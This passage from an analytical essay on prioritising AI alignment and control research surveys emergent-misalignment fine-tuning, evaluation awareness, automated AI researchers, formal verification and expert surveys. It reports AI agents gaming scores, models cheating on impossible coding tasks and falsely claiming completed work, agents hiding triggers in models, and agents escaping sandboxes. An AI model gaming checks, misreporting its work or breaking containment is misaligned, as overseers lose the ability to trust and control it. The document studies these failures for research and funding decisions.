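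Neglect did not predict results well either. Critch's scores for 2015 put the theory of ideal reasoners among the most neglected subjects. That counted strongly in its favour under 80,000 Hours' formula, but ten years later the work has had little influence on how people build AI. Human feedback did better, helped by two things the formula leaves out: another part of the company had already built the expensive model it needed, and customers wanted the result.

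People remember these four lines because each attracted a lot of attention. An idea that two people tried for a year in 2016 and then dropped probably left no trace. Suppose there were twenty early lines in all and human feedback was the only great success. The success rate would then be 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 4, and each success would have cost five times as much as the four cases suggest. Nobody has a list of the other lines, so the true number is unknown. Funding all twenty could still have been worthwhile. At $2.3 million each, they would have cost $46 million, about 2.5% of what funders expect to give in 2026.

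The costs of these lines of research are also hard to separate. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's book as one source of the concerns behind their experiments, and Christiano had spent years writing theory before he ran them. Some of the spending that seems to have produced only essays and theorems may have contributed to the one clear success.

The ranking also depends on when someone makes it. A reviewer at the end of 2019 would have known human feedback mainly as a way to train simulated robots and systems that play old video games, with a first trial on text. Interpretability looked disappointing to Google DeepMind in December 2025 and far more promising to Goodfire eleven months later. All of these judgments are based on models whose work people can still mostly check, so they are little evidence of which of the four would help with a system far more capable than its judges.

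## Experiments on current models and research done by AI

Control researchers can now make small changes to a model that was very expensive for a company to train, and study the effects. Several important results from 2025 and 2026 took little work to produce this way, but checking whether they hold for other models has usually taken much more.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training for a particular job. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world.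 Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

The finding was important because companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes, and nobody had expected a small set of bad examples to have such broad effects. But the team's best-known figure probably overstates those effects. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

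OpenAI's own researchers soon found that insecure code was only one cause of the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. They gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

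The team then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Google DeepMind's researchers found disappointing. From its list of 2.1 million items, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and narrowed these down to ten that could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The one with the strongest effect corresponded to a "toxic persona", a nasty character the model had apparently learned to imitate from its original training text.

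Few outsiders can examine the internals of a model as large as GPT-4o, so most study smaller ones that anyone can download. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 downloadable models, the largest with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They fine-tuned each downloadable model twice on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Then they asked it to complete 240 sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

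Only two of the 12 downloadable models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. A researcher who could afford only a small model would therefore probably have found nothing. The original experiment was cheap because OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4o. The InstructGPT team had similarly relied on GPT-3.

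The results also suggest that this failure gets worse as models grow, so a reassuring test on a small model may be weak evidence about a large one. The correlation with size was only 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. Other training data can also cause the problem in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with medical data in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with at most 9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

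### Reversing the damage

In one of the first remedies, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on good examples. They found that 200 examples, one thirtieth of the number used to cause the misbehaviour, were enough to remove it on their tests.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early often prevented the problem. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, and its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned only after that. Across the seven runs with the problem, stopping at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders inspect GPT-4o partway through training, but training it with a much lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, removed about three quarters of the effect.

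Early stopping is a useful precaution, but it requires a test that can detect the misalignment. In this study, a stopping point was "safe" if the model was not measurably worse than its comparison, so a small or rare fault could go unnoticed. Some other remedies only hide the problem. In one model, changing the training data so that it openly asked for the bad behaviour cut misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%, but the right prompt could bring much of the behaviour back.

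Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, directly adjusted the internal activity of four downloadable models. By changing a single feature, they could return a misaligned model almost to normal or cause a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

The same idea can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the internal direction linked to the bad persona cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% in a model with 32 billion parameters. When researchers instead steered a model with 7 billion parameters away from that direction during training, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%. Each condition had only one training run, so the increase could be a fluke, but it may also depend on the size of the model, the training data or the method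 of fine-tuning. Each test is cheap, but researchers would have to test many combinations of the three to find out, and to develop a remedy that a company could rely on.

### Training models not to break rules covertly

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to reduce covert rule-breaking, such as secretly ignoring an instruction or hiding relevant information from a user. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, to consult rules against such behaviour before acting. The trained models broke rules covertly much less often in tests.

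It is hard to tell how much of this improvement would last outside the tests. The researchers edited the models' written thoughts to add or remove the idea that someone was testing them, and the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that part of the measured improvement may therefore come from models noticing tests.

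An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model covertly breaks rules 10% of the time in normal use and 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20% of tests. Its measured rate is 8.4%. If training only taught it to recognise 80% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 3.6%, but its behaviour in normal use would not change.

Researchers can't tell whether a model's behaviour is affected by awareness of testing just by reading what it writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely after learning how evaluations work, even if they never mention a test. It also describes an earlier study in which making models more or less aware of testing had effects that varied in size and even direction between models. A developer can run a covert-behaviour test fairly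 cheaply, but needs separate research on test awareness to interpret the score, and that research becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests.

### Safety scores and general ability

A score can also improve because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with the models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. Many safety scores rose with general ability. A test of truthfulness, for example, may mostly measure how many facts a model knows. A developer could then present an ordinary increase in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

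Early research deserves less credit for a score that next year's larger model would have reached without any safety work, because the research gains a year at most. A real improvement that comes from general ability is still welcome, but safety funders don't need to pay for it. Ren's team also warned that a benchmark isn't good merely because its scores are unrelated to general ability.

Later work has found safety problems that do not go away as models improve. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe. Larger models got more facts right but were no more honest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests of the newest models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished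 a task in 29% of samples. Research on problems like these is less likely to duplicate what larger models would achieve anyway.

Researchers can separate safety from ability by comparing the same model before and after applying a safety method, and rejecting the method if the model's other skills get worse. Anthropic researchers did this when they tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves.

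### AI agents as alignment researchers

The agents' first problem, in April 2026, was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. People will face something similar if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and a model about eight times its size as the student. They measured success as follows:

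share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of questions about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each copy started from a different vague suggestion, proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and shared its results with the others. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000.

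The human effort probably cost about as much as the agents did, so the agents' advantage was mainly in their results. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other kinds of questions. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, it made no measurable difference, so it is still far from a solution, even with a score of 0.97. The researchers suspected that they had applied it too crudely.

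The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether their score went up, which revealed the correct answers. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected and tried to close the loopholes, but the agents kept finding new ones.

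In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor and compared scores. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the final score was a kind of average that fell to zero if the score on any one benchmark failed to improve. The researchers kept another benchmark secret to check the results.

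The agents' best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting badly designed goals) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on the secret benchmark. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience worked for up to eight hours each and proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each agent, those 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the processors or of setting up the experiment.

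The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made roughly 150 attempts at each problem, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' result. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human proposals 20%, but the 20% is an average over six proposals, and the best of them came much closer.

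The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. But those models had at most 14 billion parameters, and emergent misalignment from insecure code appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion. A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence about large models. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent 60 hours designing training data to improve the Opus model's alignment. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version.

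That is an impressive result for so little data. But Sonnet 5 used an automated audit to choose the training data, and the researchers used the same kind of audit to judge the outcome. They also didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

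### Research problems without a score

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas of language models, a subject closely related to emergent misalignment. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

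They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they failed because of poor judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees, so a larger budget would not have helped.

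Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. One experiment, repeated with an OpenAI model, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may well do better. For now, their results suggest that the success of Anthropic's agents depended on people having already turned each problem into a score.

Agents can also pursue a higher score at the expense of the research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects by Arcadia Impact's alignment team. In one, four to six Claude agents had to collect evidence for an essay arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and another model graded each draft. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the grades varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher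 one. The researchers asked them to do real research instead, but the agents kept following their original instruction to raise the score. The team notes that fixing the essay's conclusion in advance may have made this behaviour more likely.

In the team's most successful project, the agents had to hide a trigger in a model so that further training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so the scoring could no longer measure improvement. The agents then invented harder tests and found a method that passed them. Much the same thing happened when the team repeated the project. Even in this project, the agents' reports became so hard to read that the researchers struggled to check the work.

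People also still seem to be better at designing the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people were pivotal in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at locating cheating in a piece of research. Both weaknesses are serious in an AI researcher whose work depends on good tests.

### Proofs that a computer can check

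AI labour is most useful where answers are hard to find but easy to check. A good example is formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, in a form that a small, trusted program can check.

Formal verification has traditionally required a huge amount of skilled labor. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per year for each highly trained specialist.

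Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this because it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, coding assistants could write proofs under an expert's guidance by the end of 2025, and full automation seemed likely within years.

Kleppmann expects the difficult part to become writing the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. This still takes expertise, but far less time than writing a proof by hand. The amount of work will also depend on how much people want to prove. For instance, showing that a program can't crash because of a memory error would take less work than showing that it meets its whole specification.

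Cheaper proofs of software's properties would directly help with control. Verified software could make it harder for an AI system to escape from the computer it runs on or to tamper with the program that monitors it. But a proof only establishes the property someone chose to prove, and nobody knows how to write "does what its makers intend" in a form that a proof checker could use. Cheaper proofs would therefore not solve the central problem of alignment.

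### Will AI make early human work obsolete?

If AI labour keeps getting cheaper and better, it may seem wasteful to pay people for control research now. At the rates in Anthropic's August study, a million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of a human researcher's time or 250,000 hours of an agent's. A donor who waits will also get better agents. Ten years of human work now might save only a few days of AI work later. Similarly, later research in Bostrom's model achieves more per month than earlier research.

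This argument is already persuasive for some kinds of work. Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents starting ideas from experienced researchers and let 30 other groups choose their own direction. The two sets of groups did about equally well. Someone who spends this year looking for a way to reduce flattery in a small model slightly better on public benchmarks is probably doing work that agents could do for a few hundred dollars.

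The agents in the same study relied on earlier human work. They used other researchers' public benchmarks, and when they had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. On flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of a technique published in 2023. In one trial, agents that began without a survey of the literature closed 21% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that had one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is in the expected direction. Research that defines a problem or provides a way to measure it becomes more valuable when cheap labour is available to use it.

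Cotton-Barratt, whose models supplied much of the theory for early research, draws a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) between running experiments and deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. AI companies are already building agents to run experiments in their own research on making AI more capable, so he sees little need for safety researchers to speed up that kind of automation. Deciding what to measure is harder to automate, and the prospect of cheap experiments makes it more urgent.

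The parts of a project that agents don't make cheaper also limit the total saving. Suppose half the cost of a project is running experiments, and the other half is choosing the question and judging the answer. If agents make the experiments 37 times cheaper, the project still costs 51% as much as before.

Judging the answers may even become more expensive, because agents produce so many of them. The August study collected 1,601 proposed methods. Having a researcher check each one for an hour, at $150 an hour, would have cost about $240,000, while the agents' fees for the ten main searches came to at most $9,600. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that expense by using benchmarks to pick out the few methods worth reading about. For a question without a reliable benchmark, researchers would have to read about far more methods.

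Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that many of the most important questions in alignment are of this kind. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system just to see whether it does harm, so they have to judge how much indirect evidence proves, which people often do badly. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

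Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the odds that a new system is dangerous are initially one to one, and ten AI-written papers each give reason to halve them. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. A developer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident that the system is safe.

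Deliberate cheating makes matters worse. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, and none of it affected the methods the researchers reported. That is encouraging, but the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agents, and it relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a more capable agent might try harder.

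The usual plan is to let each generation of AI help check the next, so that people never have to assess a system far more capable than they are on their own. Errors could accumulate, however. If each check had a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake was enough to ruin those that followed, ten checks in a row would have only about a 60% chance of success. The first model also has to be trustworthy, and people have to assess it without help from an AI they already trust. They therefore need to develop methods for assessing it before they hand over the rest of the research.

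## Expert judgement and how to rate an open problem

The cost of past results can be measured roughly, but anyone choosing what to work on next has to rely partly on judgement. Most machine-learning researchers think alignment is harder than other problems in AI, and in surveys few have called it more valuable to work on now. AI safety specialists disagree with one another much more sharply, partly because they have different problems in mind.

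### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell argues that human values are very hard to pin down, and that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources to finish its task. If its goal leaves out something people care about, the system may do what its makers asked while pushing that thing to an extreme they didn't want.

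Respondents then rated how important this problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on it "today" and how hard it was. The 2016 answers are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 answers in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

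| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Problem is harder or much harder than others | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | — |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | — |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

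In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. Many researchers evidently thought the problem was important and hard, but not a better use of their time than other work.

Timing may explain some of this. In 2022, the combined forecast was that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, and Hanson's advice to wait makes sense to someone who believes that forecast. A year later the forecast was 2047, and many forecasts are now much earlier, so this reason has weakened. Respondents may also have seen no way to make progress. A comment on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests this, using Hamming's rule that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable attack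 on it.

We can't tell from either answer how much work or money the next result would take. The question about difficulty concerns the whole problem, which could be very hard and still have easy first steps. The question about value is more relevant, but it mixes importance, timing and the chance of success, and it leaves out how few people were already doing the work.

Low response rates are a smaller weakness than they seem. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation did not mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. A bigger weakness is that most respondents had not studied the subject. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

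Their forecasts also depended heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 when AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at all tasks, but 2116 when it asked when all occupations would be automated. They expected it to take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, Alpöge proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, as Williams reported. Since the respondents' forecasts missed by that much and shifted by decades with the wording, they could also be far wrong about alignment, in either direction.

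### One percent per doubling

80,000 Hours made one of the few numerical estimates of how tractable the problem is. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. At the time, the field received about $10 million a year, and 80,000 Hours put the chance of a serious catastrophe from AI within a century at 1% to 10%.

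Wiblin also stated the case for early research more directly than Bostrom or Christiano had. Because so little work had been done, he expected "quite rapid progress early on", with the easiest and most useful discoveries still available. This is compatible with 1% per doubling, because research can be good value even if it removes little of the risk. If the risk was 5%, another $10 million a year would have lowered it to 4.95%, leaving nearly all of it in place. That is still one chance in 2,000 of preventing a catastrophe, which is a bargain if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

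If every doubling had the same effect, the growth in yearly funding from about $9 million in 2017 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026 would have removed only about 7% of the risk. The estimate therefore supports the claim that the next increase in funding is good value, but implies that money alone will not solve the problem. It was also very rough. Wiblin gave the problem 4 out of 8 for solvability, on a scale where one point changes the estimate about threefold, and acknowledged that nobody knew how fast progress could be.

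80,000 Hours later raised its estimate of the risk. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%, but notes that some experts think it is as low as 0.5% or much higher than 50%. It gives the problem the highest priority, although spending on reducing the worst risks had already reached about $50 million in 2020.

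80,000 Hours says on its current page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, that the field urgently needs people with many kinds of expertise. It also describes an incident in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company, which it thinks may be the most important early warning so far. An incident like this is a reason to think the risk is large, but we can't infer from it how much of that risk another doubling of research would remove.

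### What specialists disagree about

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. A paper from November 2026 is titled *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

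Much of this disagreement is about how far the problem extends beyond current models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks very good to people who believe the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach. For them, success depends mainly on caring about safety and doing the work well. If the problems are well beyond the reach of that approach, he thinks the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

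Experiments on current models can't easily settle the matter. If training makes a model misbehave less often, an optimist can take this as evidence that the methods are improving, while a pessimist can accept the result and still expect the methods to fail on a model capable enough to evade them.

Using AI to do the research doesn't avoid the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training automated researchers on easy tasks in the hope that they will also do well on tasks people struggle to judge. To know whether this worked, people would have to predict how the training carries over, which is an unsolved research problem, or judge the difficult work directly, which they already struggle to do.

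The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence that the methods work. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think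 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a companion review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

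If METR is right, most of the present safety comes from something that will disappear as models improve. Little of that safety is then due to past control research, and we can't infer much from today's low risk about how much more research a stronger model will need. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

### Questions to ask about one problem

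An overall opinion of alignment isn't much help to someone choosing between two particular projects. Cotton-Barratt's box model gives a starting point:

chance of success per extra dollar = p / (z ln(y/z))

Here z is the money already spent, and p is the chance that someone solves the problem by the time total spending reaches y. These numbers are hard to estimate for a new problem. The formula also leaves out several things that can make its answer useless. The following questions cover most of these omissions.

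1. *Can people recognise success?* If a wrong answer looks much like a right one, researchers should discount each apparent result by the chance that it is wrong. They should also count the cost of checking it, which may exceed the cost of producing it.

2. *Is there a system to test on?* If researchers have to build one, its cost belongs to the first result. If they have to wait for more capable AI, money spent now can pay only for theory and preparation.

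3. *Does the problem divide?* A test that detects deception is useful even if nobody can prevent deception. If the parts are useful only together, the cost that matters is the cost of all of them.

4. *Is there a plan of attack?* It doesn't have to be right, but someone should be able to say what they would try first and what they would learn if it failed. Without a plan, p should be low however neglected the problem is.

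5. *Is there a known obstacle?* A proof that no method can meet a goal reduces p to zero for that goal, although a weaker version may still be possible. An obstacle can also be commercial, if a solution would make products worse and companies would refuse to use it.

6. *How many steps have to be done in order?* If the steps take longer than the time left, a larger budget may not help much, and the work will be useful only if the early steps have some value of their own.

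7. *Would industry do it anyway?* If a company is likely to solve the problem in time, outsiders can only bring the solution forward. Safety work that makes a product easier to sell is the most likely to be duplicated.

It makes sense to look for obstacles and count the steps before estimating costs, because a serious enough obstacle or too many steps can rule a problem out. Answers to the other questions usually change the estimate by some factor, often one larger than the difference in past spending.

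### Two problems from 2022

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a list of open problems in AI safety and rated each from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Honesty (a model only states what it holds to be true) and power-averseness (a model avoids gaining more power than it needs) each received three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability.

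They thought research on power-averseness had plenty of "low-hanging fruit" because almost nobody had worked on it, which is close to the general argument for early research. But they gave it only two dots for tractability because it relied on training systems to make a series of decisions, a less developed part of machine learning.

The seven questions separate the two problems more clearly than the dots do. These are plausible answers for 2022:

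| Question | Honesty | Power-averseness |
|---|---|---|
| Can people recognise success? | Partly, by comparing a model's statements with its internal activity | Only after agreeing how to measure power and how much a task requires |
| Is there a system to test on? | Yes, language models | Mostly programs that play games or control simulations |
| Does it divide? | Yes, since detecting lies is useful by itself | Partly, since measuring power is useful by itself |
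| Is there a plan? | Look for patterns that separate true statements from false ones inside a model | Penalise or limit power during training |
| Is there a known obstacle? | A capable model might learn to evade the detector | Power helps with almost any goal, and armies and companies may want it |
| How many steps in order? | Probably few | More, since the penalty needs a measure of power first |
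| Would industry do it anyway? | Partly, since customers dislike false answers | Probably not |

Honesty had the better prospects on almost every row. Hendrycks and Woodside also correctly expected it to become less neglected soon, because it was easy to explain to other machine-learning researchers. Researchers now have a benchmark for honesty, MASK, and Anthropic's agents have closed most of the measured gap on deception in small models.

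But honesty is still an open problem. The pair had seen little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and the MASK results later supported this view. GPT-5.5 has falsely claimed to have finished tasks, so the problem remains in some of the newest models.

Research on power-averseness also produced easy early results. In 2023 Hendrycks and other researchers released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that scores AI agents on how much power they seek and how much harm they do. But no method of limiting how much power a model seeks has become as standard as human feedback. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts real incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Some agents had broken out of sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

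Hendrycks and Woodside feared roughly this when they wrote that improvements in general ability would probably make power-seeking worse. Two dots for tractability was a reasonable score for both problems, but it hid the important fact that researchers could measure honesty sooner and more people wanted it. The comparison is only a weak test of the seven questions, though, because good answers for 2022 are easier to choose after seeing what happened.

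The pair rated neglectedness and tractability separately. They found nobody working on AI that could do moral philosophy, and gave it three dots for neglectedness but only one for tractability. They gave defences against adversarial examples one dot for neglectedness and two for tractability, because many people were already working on them and progress was slow but steady, which remained broadly true in the years that followed.

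### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has a million dollars and two problems to choose from. Problem A has received $300 million, and the donor thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will solve it by the time its total funding reaches a hundred times that amount. Problem B has received only $10 million, and the donor thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will solve it by the time its total funding reaches ten thousand times that amount.

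With z in millions of dollars, the formula gives:

A: 0.8 / (300 × ln 100) = 0.058% per extra million

B: 0.2 / (10 × ln 10,000) = 0.22% per extra million

If the solutions are equally valuable, a dollar does 3.75 times as much good on problem B as on problem A. B is a quarter as likely to be solved, and its wider range of possible difficulties halves the value of a dollar again, to an eighth. But B has received a thirtieth of A's funding, which multiplies that value by thirty.

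The table changes one assumption about B at a time:

| Assumption about problem B | Value of a dollar on B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.75 |
| Same chance of success, but over a range extending ten thousand times further | 1.9 |
| The chance of success is 5%, not 20% | 0.94 |
| Industry has a 75% chance of solving it in time anyway | 0.94 |
| Earlier spending was $50 million, not $10 million | 0.91 |
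| No solution is possible before another $50 million of experiments | 0 for the next million alone |

B remains the better choice even if the estimate for the upper end of its difficulty is very wrong, provided its overall chance of success stays the same. Mistakes about past spending matter far more. If the donor has overlooked $40 million of university research done under another name, A becomes slightly better. The last row is different because a large funder might still do well to pay for all the experiments, while a donor with $1 million achieves nothing unless others pay for the rest.

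Several smaller errors can have the same effect. Suppose that B has actually received $20 million, that its chance of success is 12%, and that industry has a 25% chance of solving it anyway. None of these mistakes would be surprising, but correcting all three reduces B's value to 0.91 times A's. A donor who chose B because it looked neglected is especially likely to have underestimated its funding, since work on neglected problems is often the hardest to find.

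The result also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as spending grows, as on the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants, B's thirtyfold advantage in neglectedness shrinks to about 3.6. As a rough check, if everything else stays the same, a dollar on A then does more than twice as much good as a dollar on B. Steps that must be done in sequence could matter even more. If B needs fifteen such steps of a year each and advanced AI arrives in twelve years, B's low past spending is irrelevant unless a partial solution is worth having.

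### Alignment or control for the next researcher

The same reasoning applies to a real dispute over whether alignment researchers should switch to AI control, in the narrow sense of limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Xu starts from the principle that researchers should keep switching until one more person would reduce the risk equally in either field. He guesses that this would split his readers roughly evenly between the two fields, and that a reader working on alignment has about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching.

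Xu thinks control is much more tractable than alignment. Companies and governments already have experience stopping insiders from stealing secrets, and researchers can test a safeguard without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. If a safeguard works, they can explain why in terms that security professionals might accept. Alignment researchers have no comparable group of outside experts to convince. Of the seven questions, control does well on those about recognising success, having systems to test on and having a plan.

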